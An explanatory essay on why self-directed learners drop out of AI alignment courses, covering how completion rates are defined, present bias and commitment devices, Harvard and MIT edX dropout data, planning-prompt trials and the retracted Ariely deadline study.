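# How to design AI alignment study so that self-directed learners finish

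## What counts as finishing, and why people stop

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines it almost identically, as the attempt to make systems behave in line with human intentions and values. This is difficult because a system learns to score well on whatever its makers measure, which can differ from what they want. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a content recommender whose makers want it to benefit users but measure the time users spend on the platform. Material that leaves people angry or addicted then scores well because it holds their attention. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, treats it as a contested belief that aligning systems with human values would avert catastrophe, and argues that researchers have paid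 too little attention to what those values are and whose should count.

Newcomers learn the subject in four main ways. A self-study curriculum is a published sequence of readings and exercises with no group, timetable or teacher; the programming exercises of ARENA, one of the routes into the field that Levine lists, can serve as one. In a reading group, people read the same texts and meet to discuss them. University groups often borrow their readings from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety online, and *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* includes a sample advertisement for such a group. A cohort course is one that a fixed group takes together on a shared timetable, with live discussions. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, which is free, takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours and then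 join about eight peers on a two-hour video call, where a facilitator leads the discussion. Full-time programmes ask people to clear their calendars altogether. The announcement *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!* (2026) offers nine-day camps for about 20 people, with free tuition, lodging and meals, and the Iliad Intensive, also on Levine's list, lasts a month. (People in the field use the word "fellowship" both for weekly reading groups and for full-time funded research training, so it says little about the format.)

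### Completion rates

A completion rate is the number of people who finish divided by the number in a stated starting group. Organisers have to decide who counts as finishing and who counts as starting, and these decisions can affect the rate more than anything that happens in the course.

In a hypothetical eight-week alignment course, 100 people sign up, and 40 of them tick a box on the form saying they intend to finish. Sixty people attend the first session. By the end, 36 have attended at least six of the eight sessions, 24 have done all the reading and 12 have handed in a project. Of the 40 who ticked the box, 30 have attended at least six sessions, 20 have done all the reading and 10 have handed in a project.

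| Starting group | Attended six of eight sessions | Read everything | Handed in a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who signed up | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| 60 who came to the first session | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 40 who meant to finish | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The completion rate of this one course can correctly be given as 12%, 75%, or any of seven figures in between. Which one is useful depends on the question. Dividing by sign-ups shows how many of the people an advertisement attracts go on to finish. Dividing by first-session attenders is a better measure of the course itself, though it leaves out everyone who lost interest while waiting for it to start. The bottom row comes closest to measuring how many people want to finish and don't, but it relies on a tick box, and intentions change. Asking people at the end whether they got what they came for is worse still, because those who left early seldom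 answer.

Real programmes differ in the same way. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs discussion programmes, gives its certificate to anyone who attends six of eight sessions and submits an exit survey. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, an earlier BlueDot course, gave one only to people who submitted a project. In the invented course, 36 people would get a certificate under the attendance rule (if they all filled in the survey) and 12 would under the project rule.

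In its review of the alignment course that began in June 2024, BlueDot Impact reports that 67% of participants attended session 8, at the end of the taught part, and 50% submitted a project. Judges rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, so 28% of participants submitted a high-quality project. Each of these three rates is a defensible completion rate, and "half of them finished" gives only one. The 50% figure doesn't apply to BlueDot's present course, because the project is now a separate 30-hour course, and a person can finish the readings and discussions without starting one.

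Formats also differ in who counts as a starter. Joining a free online course on edX takes a few clicks, and the low completion figures for such courses usually count everyone who clicked. BlueDot's participants had applied and been selected. A self-study curriculum on a public web page has no list of starters, so nobody can compute its completion rate without first finding a way to count them.

### Who joined, and what the course did

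Even when two completion rates use the same definition of finishing, the gap between them can come entirely from differences in who joined (a selection effect).

Suppose that 60% of keen learners and 10% of curious ones finish an alignment course, whichever course they take. An open course enrolls 50 of each, and 35 people finish. A second course has the same readings and discussions but requires a two-page application, which deters most of the curious learners. It enrolls 90 keen learners and 10 curious ones, and 55 people finish. The application raised the completion rate by 20 percentage points by changing who enrolled, without helping anyone finish.

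Fees, inconvenient meeting times and requirements to find a study partner can sort people in the same way. Researchers can try to correct for the differences by comparing people of the same age or education, but this removes only the differences that someone measured, and the data rarely include how keen people were.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. The researcher takes people who have already joined and randomly assigns each of them to, say, a weekly group call or the readings alone. Both groups then have about the same proportion of keen people, people with small children, people with a physics degree, and people with any other trait, including those nobody thought to ask about. If the two completion rates differ by more than chance would produce, the call made the difference. The researcher has to count everyone in their assigned group, including people assigned to a call who never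 joined one, because dropping them would leave a keener call group and bring back the selection effect. The result holds for the sort of people who took part, so a trial among applicants to a competitive programme is weak evidence about someone who starts a reading list on their own.

A selective course does not necessarily admit the people most likely to finish. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* compared applicants whom reviewers had marked "strong yes" with the others. Of the "strong yes" group, 14% submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% were highly engaged, compared with 30%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Based on interviews, BlueDot suggests that the strongest applicants were often keener but also busier, and that the two effects cancelled out. This explanation is a guess, but the figures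 do suggest that applicants who impress reviewers don't necessarily have more time to study.

### Present bias

Some people stop because they no longer want to go on. Others want to go on, and keep meaning to. The standard account of the second group in economics is present bias: people give extra weight to costs and rewards that come now. In its simplest form,

value now = immediate payoff + β × later payoffs

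where β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 1 there is no bias. The lower β is, the more the present counts against everything else. (The full version has a second parameter for ordinary impatience, which shrinks payoffs steadily with distance. Over a few days it hardly matters, and the example below leaves it out.)

Say that a chapter costs 6 units of effort on the day of reading and brings 10 units of benefit later. It is plainly worth reading. For a learner with β = 0.7, the options look like this today:

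- read it today: −6 + 0.7 × 10 = 1
- read it tomorrow: 0.7 × (−6 + 10) = 2.8
- never read it: 0

The learner would rather read the chapter today than never, but would most like to read it tomorrow, because they discount tomorrow's effort along with the later benefit. So they put it off. The next day they face the same choice and put it off again. Each one-day delay seems sensible, but the chapter stays unread for as long as the learner keeps believing they will read it tomorrow.

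A binding deadline fixes this. If today is the last possible day, the 2.8 is no longer available, so the learner chooses between 1 and 0 and does the reading.

With β = 0.5 the deadline fails. Reading today is now worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, which is worse than never reading at all. Planning to read tomorrow is still worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so this learner sincerely intends to do it, and would even be glad of a deadline the evening before. When the day comes, they let it pass. What can work is a forfeit. If missing the deadline means losing an amount F at some later date, then skipping the chapter is worth −0.5 × F, and reading at −1 becomes the better choice once F is above 2. (If the learner had to pay on the spot, anything above 1 would do, because β does not shrink an immediate loss.)

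Such an arrangement is called a commitment device: a person makes it now to restrict or penalise their own later choices. In one version, the deposit contract, people put up their own money and lose it if they miss a goal. Researchers have tested deadlines, mostly with students, and deposits, in several settings. The results are less clear-cut than the arithmetic.

A date in a private calendar isn't really binding, because most alignment readings stay on the web for good and a learner who misses the date can still read the chapter the next day. The forfeit therefore has to be large enough to make reading today better than reading tomorrow, not just better than never reading. It must exceed about 2.6 for the learner with β = 0.7, and 6 for the learner with β = 0.5. A weekly discussion is closer to a binding deadline, because the group talks about the chapter on Wednesday and then moves on,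 so a learner who reads it late loses part of the benefit.

Learners also have to sign up for the device. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) distinguishes "sophisticated" people, who foresee their own present bias, from "naive" people, who expect to behave tomorrow exactly as they now want to. A fully naive learner is certain they will read the chapter, so they see no reason to risk money on it.

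### Why people start projects and do not finish them

A chapter is a single piece of work, but courses and research projects come in stages, and a person can stop between them after doing the early stages and get nothing for it. O'Donoghue and Rabin model this as a project with two stages. The first takes effort c and the second takes effort k, each on the day the person does it. Starting the day after both are complete, the project yields a benefit of v every day. On any day the person can do the next stage or do nothing.

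The daily benefit is a naive person's only reason to hurry. Putting a stage off by a day moves its effort into the future, which makes that effort feel smaller today by (1 − β) times its size. It also loses one day of benefit, which feels like a loss of β × v. If ordinary impatience is negligible, the naive person therefore does a stage only if its effort is below β × v / (1 − β), and otherwise puts it off for ever. Whether they finish depends on the harder of the two stages, not on the total effort.

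Numbers make the consequence clearer. With β = 0.7 and v = 3, the threshold is 7. Take a project that costs 12 in all:

- split 6 and 6, the person does both stages and finishes
- split 8 and 4, the person never starts
- split 4 and 8, the person starts, pays the 4, and never finishes

The person wants the benefit equally in all three cases. O'Donoghue and Rabin's central result is that people start projects and don't finish them when the later stages take more effort than the earlier ones. They also show that the wasted effort has no upper limit in principle. However much effort the first stage takes, some second stage would lead a person who is at least somewhat naive to complete the first and then abandon the project.

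Putting the hard part first spares the naive person wasted effort, because they never begin, but it doesn't help them finish. For a given total effort, an even split makes finishing most likely.

When naive people arrange their own work, they choose the opposite. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a 12-hour job on which nobody can work more than 8 hours a day. The naive person does 4 hours now and leaves 8 for tomorrow, because effort always seems smaller when it is deferred. If each hour takes one unit of effort, this is the split in the list above that ends in an abandoned project. Freedom over the schedule makes naive people more likely to start and less likely to finish, which is a problem for any format whose selling point is that learners set their own pace.

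The same bias can leave people with many half-finished projects. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, someone with several projects open will begin new ones before completing old ones if starting is easier than finishing. In one of their examples, a doctoral student tries out topics, which takes 20 units of effort each, and must then put in 95 to write one up. At β = 0.99, a bias of one per cent, the naive student tries 15 or 16 topics on average and still has only a 48% chance of finishing the chosen one.

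The paper doesn't test this theory on data, and two of the theory's assumptions fit study badly. The basic model gives no benefit until the project is complete, whereas someone who reads half a curriculum keeps what they learned. It also assumes that people know in advance how much effort each stage will take. Still, alignment courses often have a similar structure, with a few hours of reading a week followed by an independent piece of work. In BlueDot Impact's June 2024 course, participation fell from 67% at session 8 to 50% at project submission, and some participants found it hard to do anything substantial in the 20 hours allowed. Present bias would produce such a drop, but BlueDot also reports more ordinary problems that would do the same. People got stuck on programming, and several could not find the submission deadline.

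### Other reasons for stopping

O'Donoghue and Rabin use "procrastination" only for someone who thinks doing the task today is better than never doing it, expects to do it soon, and keeps putting it off. By that definition, the learner with β = 0.7 was procrastinating, but the learner with β = 0.5 was not, because when the day came, the second learner did not think the chapter was worth the effort. A commitment device can help either of them, since both wanted in advance to read the chapter. It can't help someone who would be right to stop even without present bias.

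Some people stop because they have already met their goal. An engineer may join a course to find out what interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network) is, learn that by week three and leave. The remaining weeks would take effort and bring little benefit. Most completion statistics would still include this engineer as a dropout, and a forfeit for quitting would only have pushed them to sit through material they did not need.

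Some people stop because they discover that they dislike research, or that they would rather work on AI policy than on the technical problem. The course has helped them by making this clear early, and a commitment device that kept them to the end would have taken more of their time.

Learners may also stop because the material is too hard, even though they want to continue. In BlueDot Impact's June 2024 course, the session on interpretability had the highest ratings for its readings but also drew the most complaints. Several came from people who found the readings very tricky, and more than one suggested spreading the session over two. The stated reading times for technical texts were also often too short. In the earlier example, if a learner expects an effort of 6 and the reading takes 9, then at β = 0.7 the value of reading today falls from 1 to −2, and a deadline that would have worked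 no longer does. A large enough forfeit might still make them put in the hours, but they would still lack the linear algebra they need. The remedies are honest time estimates, stated prerequisites and someone to ask.

Lack of time is the reason learners on free online courses give most readily for stopping, and the hardest to interpret. Some have the hours but spend them on something else each evening. They are postponing the course, and a commitment device may well help them. Others have a sick child or a job that takes the whole week. The Centre for Effective Altruism lets people whose schedules clash ask for another session time or move to a later round, which helps when the shortage is temporary. When it is permanent, a penalty won't help. Someone with three hours a week can't keep up with the part-time version of BlueDot's technical course, which takes five, whether or not they have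 money at stake.

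## Harvard and MIT's free online courses, 2012 to 2020

A massive open online course, or MOOC, is a course on the web that anyone may join, usually for free. In May 2012 academics at Harvard and MIT created edX, a platform for MOOCs. Learners watch recorded lectures and do exercises that a computer marks. They usually study alone, at hours they choose, and nobody follows up if they stop. In these respects a MOOC resembles an alignment reading list on a public web page. Unlike such a list, edX requires people to register and logs what they do afterwards, so researchers can count how many started and how many finished.

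*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) covers all 565 runs of the 261 courses that Harvard and MIT offered on edX up to May 2018. These runs had 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people. In the average run, 52% of those who registered never opened the course.

The paper's completion rates exclude these no-shows. They cover only "participants", who registered and then viewed the course at least once, and the paper counts anyone who reached a passing grade as having finished. It also gives separate rates for participants who said in a survey at the start that they intended to complete the course, and for those who paid to enter the "verified track", which leads to a certificate.

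| Year (June to May) | All participants | Said they intended to finish | Paid for the verified track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 4.96% | 11.51% | 44.23% |
| 2014–15 | 5.91% | 17.74% | 50.17% |
| 2015–16 | 4.13% | 16.44% | 49.73% |
| 2016–17 | 3.98% | 16.13% | 56.43% |
| 2017–18 | 3.13% | 15.42% | 46.02% |

The rates in the first column are even lower if they include people who registered but never started. In 2017–18 there were at least 1.72 million registrations and 30,650 completions, so fewer than 1.8% of registrations ended in a pass. A stricter definition of who counts as a starter raises the rate. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, describes one edX course that nearly 20,000 people registered for in 2014. Only 6% of them reached a grade of at least 50%, but 24% had been active, so about a quarter of the active learners reached that grade.

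Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente conclude that six years of investment in course design and research on learning did not meaningfully improve completion. Among all participants, the completion rate fell by almost half after 2014–15.

The data stop in May 2018, when edX decided to start putting previously free material behind paywalls. Rates from later years would come from a different product with a different mix of learners, so the table shows how free courses did in their first years and is only a rough guide to current rates.

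### Learners who meant to finish

Defenders of MOOCs reasonably object that completion rates like 3% count people who never meant to finish as dropouts. These people join a free course to look around, to watch the one lecture they need, or because a friend sent them the link.

If a lack of intention fully explained the low completion rates, nearly everyone who intended to finish would have done so. In 2017–18, 15.42% of them did (middle column of the table). That is about five times the 3% rate for all participants, so the objection is partly right, and a large share of the people who didn't finish had declared no intention of finishing. But even in the best year, 82% of those who intended to finish did not. Ekstrom (2026), in *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education*, cites research in which about half of the people who form an intention act on it, a much higher share than on edX.

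The 15% figure may be too high, because people who fill in a survey before a course are probably keener than people who skip it. On the other hand, ticking "I intend to complete" takes little effort, and some of those who ticked it will have found early on that the course was not what they wanted.

The survey can't show how many of the people who stopped had wanted to carry on. In 2017–18, only 42,005 of the 980,589 participants, about 4%, were on record as intending to finish. Of these, 35,527 did not, but they made up less than 4% of the roughly 950,000 participants who did not finish. The survey also predicts completion poorly. Almost four in five of that year's completions came from people who were not on record as intending to finish, presumably in large part because they never answered the question.

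Perhaps many of those who stopped were only taking a break. The registration records don't support this. Of the people who first registered in 2012–13, 38% registered for a Harvard or MIT course again the following year. The share fell with each new intake, and for those who first came in 2016–17 it was 10%. (The records would miss a learner who went back to an old course without registering for anything, so they set no firm limit on how many returned.)

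### Learners who paid

In 2017–18, the completion rate among people who paid for the verified track was almost 15 times the rate among all participants. This difference doesn't by itself show that paying makes people finish, so it isn't enough reason for a course organiser to start charging.

But the gap may be a selection effect, because learners chose whether to pay. Someone who needs the certificate for a job has a reason to buy it, but already had a reason to finish. People with more money or free time may also be more likely both to pay and to finish. Learners who wait to see how the first weeks go, and pay once they are likely to pass, finish at a high rate because of the progress they made before paying.

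The yearly counts in Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's supplementary tables show how much sorting of this kind can distort a rate. Between 2013–14 and 2017–18 the number of people on the paid track rose from 6,790 to 46,326. Subtracting them from all participants leaves the learners who paid nothing, and their completion rate went like this:

- 2013–14: 4.7%
- 2014–15: 4.9%
- 2015–16: 2.9%
- 2016–17: 1.6%
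- 2017–18: 1.0%

By the last year, about 5% of participants were paying, and they accounted for 70% of all completions. Part of this shift must come from keen learners moving from the free group to the paid one, which lowers the free group's completion rate even if everyone studies as much as before.

Moves between the two groups can't explain why the overall completion rate also fell. One possible reason is the loss of free certificates, which had evidently all but disappeared by 2017–18. In 2013–14 the courses gave out about 60,000 certificates, but only 3,003 paying learners passed, so nearly all of the certificates must have been free. In 2017–18 the courses gave out about 21,000, very close to the number of paying learners who passed. Learners who weren't going to pay then had less reason to take the final exam, and could still watch every lecture and learn the subject without it. This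 explanation is a guess, because the courses and the people taking them also changed over those years. If it is right, completion fell partly because fewer people were collecting proof that they had learned something.

The arithmetic of present bias gives another reason to doubt that a fee works by itself. A fee that a learner has already paid is gone whether they read tonight's chapter or not, so it drops out of the comparison between reading today, reading tomorrow and never reading. What remains is the certificate, which adds to the later benefit of finishing. Real people may well hate to waste money they have spent, but that is a claim about psychology which the edX table can't test. To test it, someone would have to take learners who were all willing to pay, charge a random half of them and compare the two halves. (Deposit contracts are a different arrangement, with trials of their own.)

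### Dropout at the ends of chapters

A completion rate doesn't show when people leave a course. *Going over the cliff* (Chen, Sonnert and colleagues, 2020) examined this in two Harvard courses. One was an astronomy course on planets outside the solar system and the search for life, with 12,913 learners. The other was CS50x, an introduction to computer science, with 20,134. Both courses consist of chapters divided into units, and each unit ends with a problem set. The study counted learners as getting through a unit if they completed its problem set.

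Just under a quarter of the astronomy learners completed every problem set, compared with about one in twenty in computer science. Yet more of the computer science learners had said beforehand that they were motivated to finish (67% against 52%), so stated motivation is a weak basis for comparing courses. The programming exercises may have been harder.

Dropout usually declines as a course goes on, because the people most likely to leave go early. Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to this decline and then measured whether dropout at the first unit of a new chapter lay above the curve. In simplified form their model is

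log-odds of leaving at unit m = a + b·m + c·m² + d·C + other terms

where C is 1 if the unit opens a new chapter and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms allow for age, gender, motivation, previous knowledge and how active the learner was in the unit before. The odds of leaving are the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying, and opening a chapter multiplies them by e to the power d.

This multiplier was about 1.9 in both courses. A learner who had just finished a chapter had nearly double the odds of leaving that the same learner would have had at that point in the middle of one. The coefficients in the paper's table give multipliers of 1.4 for astronomy and 2.0 for computer science, apparently from a version of the model without the m² term. Modelling choices like this change the size of the effect but not its direction.

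In astronomy, the effect grew with each change of chapter. The first change multiplied the odds of dropping out by 1.2, the second by 3.3 and the third by almost 12. Very few people were leaving by the third change, so even that multiplier added only 3.6 percentage points to the chance of dropping out, after 2 at the first and 2.5 at the second. From these figures, the chance of leaving works out at roughly 4% at the third change, compared with well under 1% at an ordinary unit at that stage. In computer science, the changes of chapter added 14 and 15 points, with no clear growth from one to the next.

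Chen and colleagues did not find the difference they expected between astronomy and programming. They had reasoned that people take astronomy for pleasure and can stop whenever their curiosity is satisfied, while someone learning to program for work needs the whole set of skills. The results suggest that finishing a chapter gives people a sense of closure, and that some of those who leave have learned what they came to learn. An engineer who joins an alignment course for the week on interpretability and then leaves would fit this explanation. If so, part of the dropout at chapter endings is not a failure of the course.

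A sudden rise in difficulty could also explain why learners were lost at the change of chapter. A learner counts as lost there if they finish the old chapter but do not complete the first problem set of the new one, which includes people who tried that problem set and got stuck. In CS50x, each chapter introduced new programming languages: C in the first, Python and SQL in the second, and JavaScript in the third. The third chapter had only one unit, so the second change of chapter was also the last step of the course. Closure, fatigue and a sudden rise in difficulty would all look the same in these records. Chen and colleagues themselves call two courses a rather shaky basis for generalising. They also had to leave out learners who skipped about (around 9% in astronomy and 6% in computer science), because their method needs everyone to take the units in order.

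They advise course designers to borrow the cliffhanger from television: end a chapter on an open question, preview the next one, and explain early on how the chapters fit together. Both courses already did some of this, and dropout still jumped. The study didn't compare a course with cliffhangers to the same course without them, so the advice is plausible but untested. Another result may be more useful to someone overseeing a group of learners. The more active people were in one unit, the less likely they were to leave at the next, so a quiet week is a sign that a learner may drop out.

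### Planning prompts in three early tests

Most of the remedies researchers tested took very little money or effort to add to an online course. One was the planning prompt, which asks people to write down, before they begin, how they will fit the work into their lives. In other settings, such prompts have led more people to get vaccinated, go for cancer screening or vote. They seem well suited to learners who intend to finish but don't.

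In *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses*, Yeomans and Reich (2017) added open-ended planning questions to the opening survey of three Harvard courses for some learners but not others. The questions took a few minutes to answer and raised completion by 29% in relative terms, which would take a course's completion rate from 14% to about 18%. The effect was largest among people who were also enrolled at an ordinary school or university.

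Certificate payments also rose by 40%. Since the questions were about planning, this is further evidence that learners pay partly because they are on course to finish.

Yeomans and Reich also read the plans and found that learners whose plans focused on specific times were unlikely to complete the course, which fits poorly with the usual advice about planning. This doesn't show that naming a time does harm, because learners weren't randomly assigned to write one sort of plan or another. Those who wrote "Tuesdays from nine to ten" may have had only that hour free.

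Other trials from around the same time gave less encouraging results. In 2016 Baker, Evans and Dee reported a trial in which they emailed a prompt, with a link to a scheduling tool, to a random sample of people who had enrolled in an online course at least two days before it began. The prompt had small but statistically significant negative effects. In another trial, in an online course for credit at an American public university, a scheduling prompt had an early benefit that didn't last. Researchers invited some of the students to schedule the lectures in advance. These students scored roughly a third of a standard deviation higher than the rest on the first quiz, mostly because of gains among those who rated themselves worst at managing time. But they did slightly worse than the others on the last week's quiz, and the two groups' overall course scores did not differ.

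Andor, Fels and colleagues (2018), in *Do Planning Prompts Increase Educational Success?*, ran four large randomised trials of a planning prompt in MOOCs. They gave it to learners regardless of when they had enrolled or whether they answered a survey. Overall, the prompt had no detectable effect on completion, and the results were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 3% or a loss of more than 7%. The 29% gain in the Harvard trial is far outside that range.

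In one course the prompt raised completion by 19%, which Andor and colleagues take as a sign that the effect varies from course to course. It may, but testing four courses separately at the usual 5% significance level gives a nearly one-in-five chance of finding at least one "effect" even if the prompt had no effect in any of them.

These results might differ because the prompts went to different groups. Yeomans and Reich prompted only people who had shown some interest by answering a survey, whereas Andor and colleagues prompted everyone. A planning prompt is unlikely to help someone who doesn't intend to study. This was a reasonable hypothesis in 2018, and the next trial could test it.

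### A trial with a quarter of a million students

Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested five short exercises in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford over two and a half years. Yeomans was also on the team, so he and Reich were retesting the 29% effect they had found earlier. The team registered its hypotheses publicly before analysing the data and expected medium to large effects like those in earlier studies.

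Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* describes an experiment in which 269,169 students took part between September 2016 and May 2019. Before the course, students filled in a survey about themselves and were then randomly assigned either one of several exercises or none. Three of the exercises were about planning and self-regulation. In one, students picked someone to hold them accountable for their progress. In a separate exercise, which the researchers called "value-relevance", students chose values that mattered to them and wrote about how completing the course reflected those values.

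None of the five exercises significantly raised completion overall. The planning exercises made students more active in the first few weeks, but the difference then disappeared. Reich, who teaches at MIT, said the team had expected to spend six to nine months on the study, get results similar to earlier ones "and be heroes" (Young, 2020, *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*).

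Here, too, only people who answered a survey received the prompts, and the effect on completion still did not appear, so the simple form of the survey explanation is wrong. A narrower version is still possible. According to the Gazette, the earlier gain of up to 29% applied to committed students who were fluent in English, and prompts might help only such students. If so, the 29% figure does not predict the gain for a typical online learner.

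Kizilcec and colleagues write that moving from a few courses to many can shrink the average effect of such exercises by an order of magnitude. It is worth seeing what that means for anyone who wants to run a test. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the completion rate, averaged over the two groups, and d is the difference to detect, both written as fractions. (With this many people, a real difference of size d will show up as statistically significant about four times in five.) To detect a rise from 14% to 18%, a relative gain like that of the first trial, takes about 1,300 people in each group. If the true effect is a tenth of that, it takes well over 100,000.

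Few organisations that teach alignment could recruit even the smaller number for a single trial. In a course that half of the participants normally finish, a trial with 100 people in each group can reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. A better reminder or a friendlier first email might bring a small improvement, but a trial of that size would be unlikely to detect it. When a small trial does show a statistically significant gain, the estimate is quite likely to be too high.

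Present bias may explain why the planning exercises worked for two weeks and then stopped, though Kizilcec and colleagues did not settle the question. A plan does not change the learner's incentives. When the evening comes, a learner with β = 0.7 still prefers reading tomorrow to reading today, and breaking a promise made in a survey has no consequences. A plan can stop people from forgetting a task or failing to set aside time for it. That may be enough for a vaccination, which takes one appointment, but a course takes dozens of evenings, and by the third week the learner has probably not looked at the plan since writing it.

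Repeating the message may not be enough. The economist Oreopoulos and his co-authors tried something similar with college students, who did a planning exercise and then received study tips, reminders and offers of help by text message throughout the academic year. Students joined in readily at first, and the programme ran as designed. Students may have studied slightly more, but the programme had no effect on credits, grades or staying enrolled at any of the sites, and the estimates were precise. The researchers suggest that an effective programme may need stronger incentives, or specific guidance on what to do during the hours set aside. A self-study curriculum can supply that guidance by scheduling "exercises 1 to 4" for Tuesday rather than "study alignment", so that learners have less to decide when they sit down to work.

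### Value-relevance exercises

The one partial success in the large trial concerned people in poorer countries, who finish MOOCs less often. In 2017–18, by Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's counts, 1.5% of registrations from countries that the United Nations rates very high in human development ended in a certificate. From countries rated low, 0.5% did. (Certificates cost money by then, so part of that gap is about income.)

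Part of the gap may also be psychological. Someone who suspects that a course from Harvard or Stanford is not meant for people like them may take an early difficulty as proof and leave. Writing about their own values is supposed to weaken this reaction. Two earlier trials had tested short exercises of this type, one in a Stanford computer science course with 2,286 learners and the other in a Harvard public policy course with 1,165. The exercises roughly doubled how long learners from less-developed countries persisted, and writing about values raised their completion rate from 17% to 41%, reversing the gap. These results came from small samples, however. Only 16% of the learners in the Stanford course came from less-developed countries, or about 370 people divided among the conditions.

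In the large trial, value-relevance exercises again raised completion in less-developed countries, by almost 3% according to the Gazette. Even if that means percentage points, it is about an eighth of the earlier gain. The gain appeared in both years of the study, which makes it more credible than a subgroup result found once after a long search. But the exercises helped only in courses where learners from less-developed countries were already finishing at a much lower rate than others. In some courses without such a gap, they lowered completion.

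To use this, an organiser would have to know in advance which kind of course they are running. Kizilcec and colleagues tried to predict it with machine learning, with very little success. They also used the first year's data to train algorithms that chose an exercise for each student in the second year. The students did no better than they would have with exercises assigned at random, or with none.

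Reich and Kizilcec conclude from these failures that context matters. Kizilcec told Young that some findings can generalise once researchers understand the conditions in which they apply. Reich would like researchers who find something that works in one place to ask what they must change for it to work in another. Ekstrom, writing six years later about courses for doctors, likewise infers that prompts may need to be targeted and personalised.

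The value-relevance result gives this view some support. There is less support for it in the case of planning prompts, because nobody has identified conditions under which they reliably raise completion, and the most serious attempt at personalisation made no difference. More promisingly, Ekstrom cites a 2023 study in which personalised reminders raised students' clicks on course resources from 415 to 778 in one group of courses and from 304 to 446 in another. But clicks measure activity, which the planning exercises had also raised for a week or two without getting more people to finish.

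The simpler reading is that a few minutes of writing at the start of a course has a very small effect on what people do two months later, and that the first trials overestimated it by chance. Either way, someone designing alignment study has no good reason to expect much from a planning questionnaire, though including one does little harm because it takes only a few minutes. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente had already written that most established research finds that advisors, tutors and peer groups are the supports that matter most to students. Free online courses had left these out to keep costs down.

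## The retracted study of self-imposed deadlines

A deadline is a stronger measure than a planning questionnaire, because missing it has consequences. For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that deadlines help people get work done was *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, the notice cited a failed replication and two blog posts describing signs of tampering in the data from both main experiments.

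The paper's results no longer count as evidence, but anyone who reads about procrastination is likely to come across them. Lecturers in economics and psychology have assigned the paper for years, and it has more than 2,100 citations on Google Scholar.

### What the paper reported

Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people will set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, and that these deadlines improve their work, but that people don't choose the best possible ones.

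In the first experiment, 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT each had to write three short papers. One section had a paper due every four weeks, while students in the second chose their own due dates at the start of the term. The late penalty was 1% per day in both sections. Students in the second section could have made everything due on the last day and still handed papers in early, so anyone who picked an earlier date was using a commitment device. The section with evenly spaced deadlines got higher final grades, about 89 on average compared with 86. Among students who chose their own dates, those who spread their deadlines out reportedly did better than those who didn't, which closed 59% of the gap.

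In the second experiment, sixty participants had 21 days to proofread three ten-page texts, each containing 100 errors. They earned 10 cents per error found and lost $1 for each day a text was late. Twenty had to hand in a text every seven days, twenty chose their own deadlines, and twenty had a single deadline on the last day. The group with evenly spaced deadlines averaged 136.1 corrections, the group with the single deadline averaged 71.1, and the group that chose its own deadlines fell in between.

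The practical lesson seemed obvious. A teacher should set evenly spaced deadlines, or at least get students to set their own.

### The replication

The economists Hyndman and Bisin (2026) repeated the proofreading experiment in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*. When they asked for the original materials in 2014, Wertenbroch replied that Ariely had run the studies, and Ariely replied that he no longer had the instructions. Hyndman and Bisin therefore had to rebuild the experiment. They made the texts with the same online generator of nonsensical postmodern prose, inserted 100 errors in each, doubled the payments and penalties, and moved the work onto a website.

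In a 2025 manuscript of the paper, they describe recruiting 124 people and randomly assigning at least 40 to each of the three conditions. They found no significant difference between the conditions in errors found, days late or money earned. The three F statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them, were 0.18, 0.35 and 0.22. F is around 1 when only chance is at work, and here it had to exceed about 3.07 to be significant. In 2024, Hyndman and Bisin ran an almost identical experiment with 120 people, but assigned whole sessions to a condition. It also showed no benefit from deadlines.

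The two versions of the experiment also differ in how many people finished. Ariely and Wertenbroch mentioned no dropouts, which implies that all 60 participants handed in all three texts. In the replication, only about four in ten did. People with evenly spaced deadlines handed in the largest share of their texts, 52%, but the differences between conditions could easily be due to chance.

With about 41 people per condition, a trial can reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations in the number of errors found. The original difference was 2.5 standard deviations, so Hyndman and Bisin would almost certainly have seen it if it were real, but they could have missed a modest benefit. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes given earlier, they could reliably detect a difference in completion only if it was about 30 percentage points or more. Their result is good evidence against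 a huge effect, but little evidence for or against a gain of five or ten points.

Poor data could also explain the null result, and Hyndman and Bisin checked for it. People who found many errors in one text also found many in the others, and those who reported spending longer found more. The measurements evidently captured real differences in effort or skill.

### The evidence of tampering

Hyndman had asked for the original data in 2006, when he was a doctoral student, and received three spreadsheets from Ariely's MIT email address. He and Bisin compared them with their own results in a June 2024 draft of the replication. That October, at the request of the journal's editors, they asked Ariely for permission to publish an analysis of the files. He refused, arguing among other things that the files might not be the actual data.

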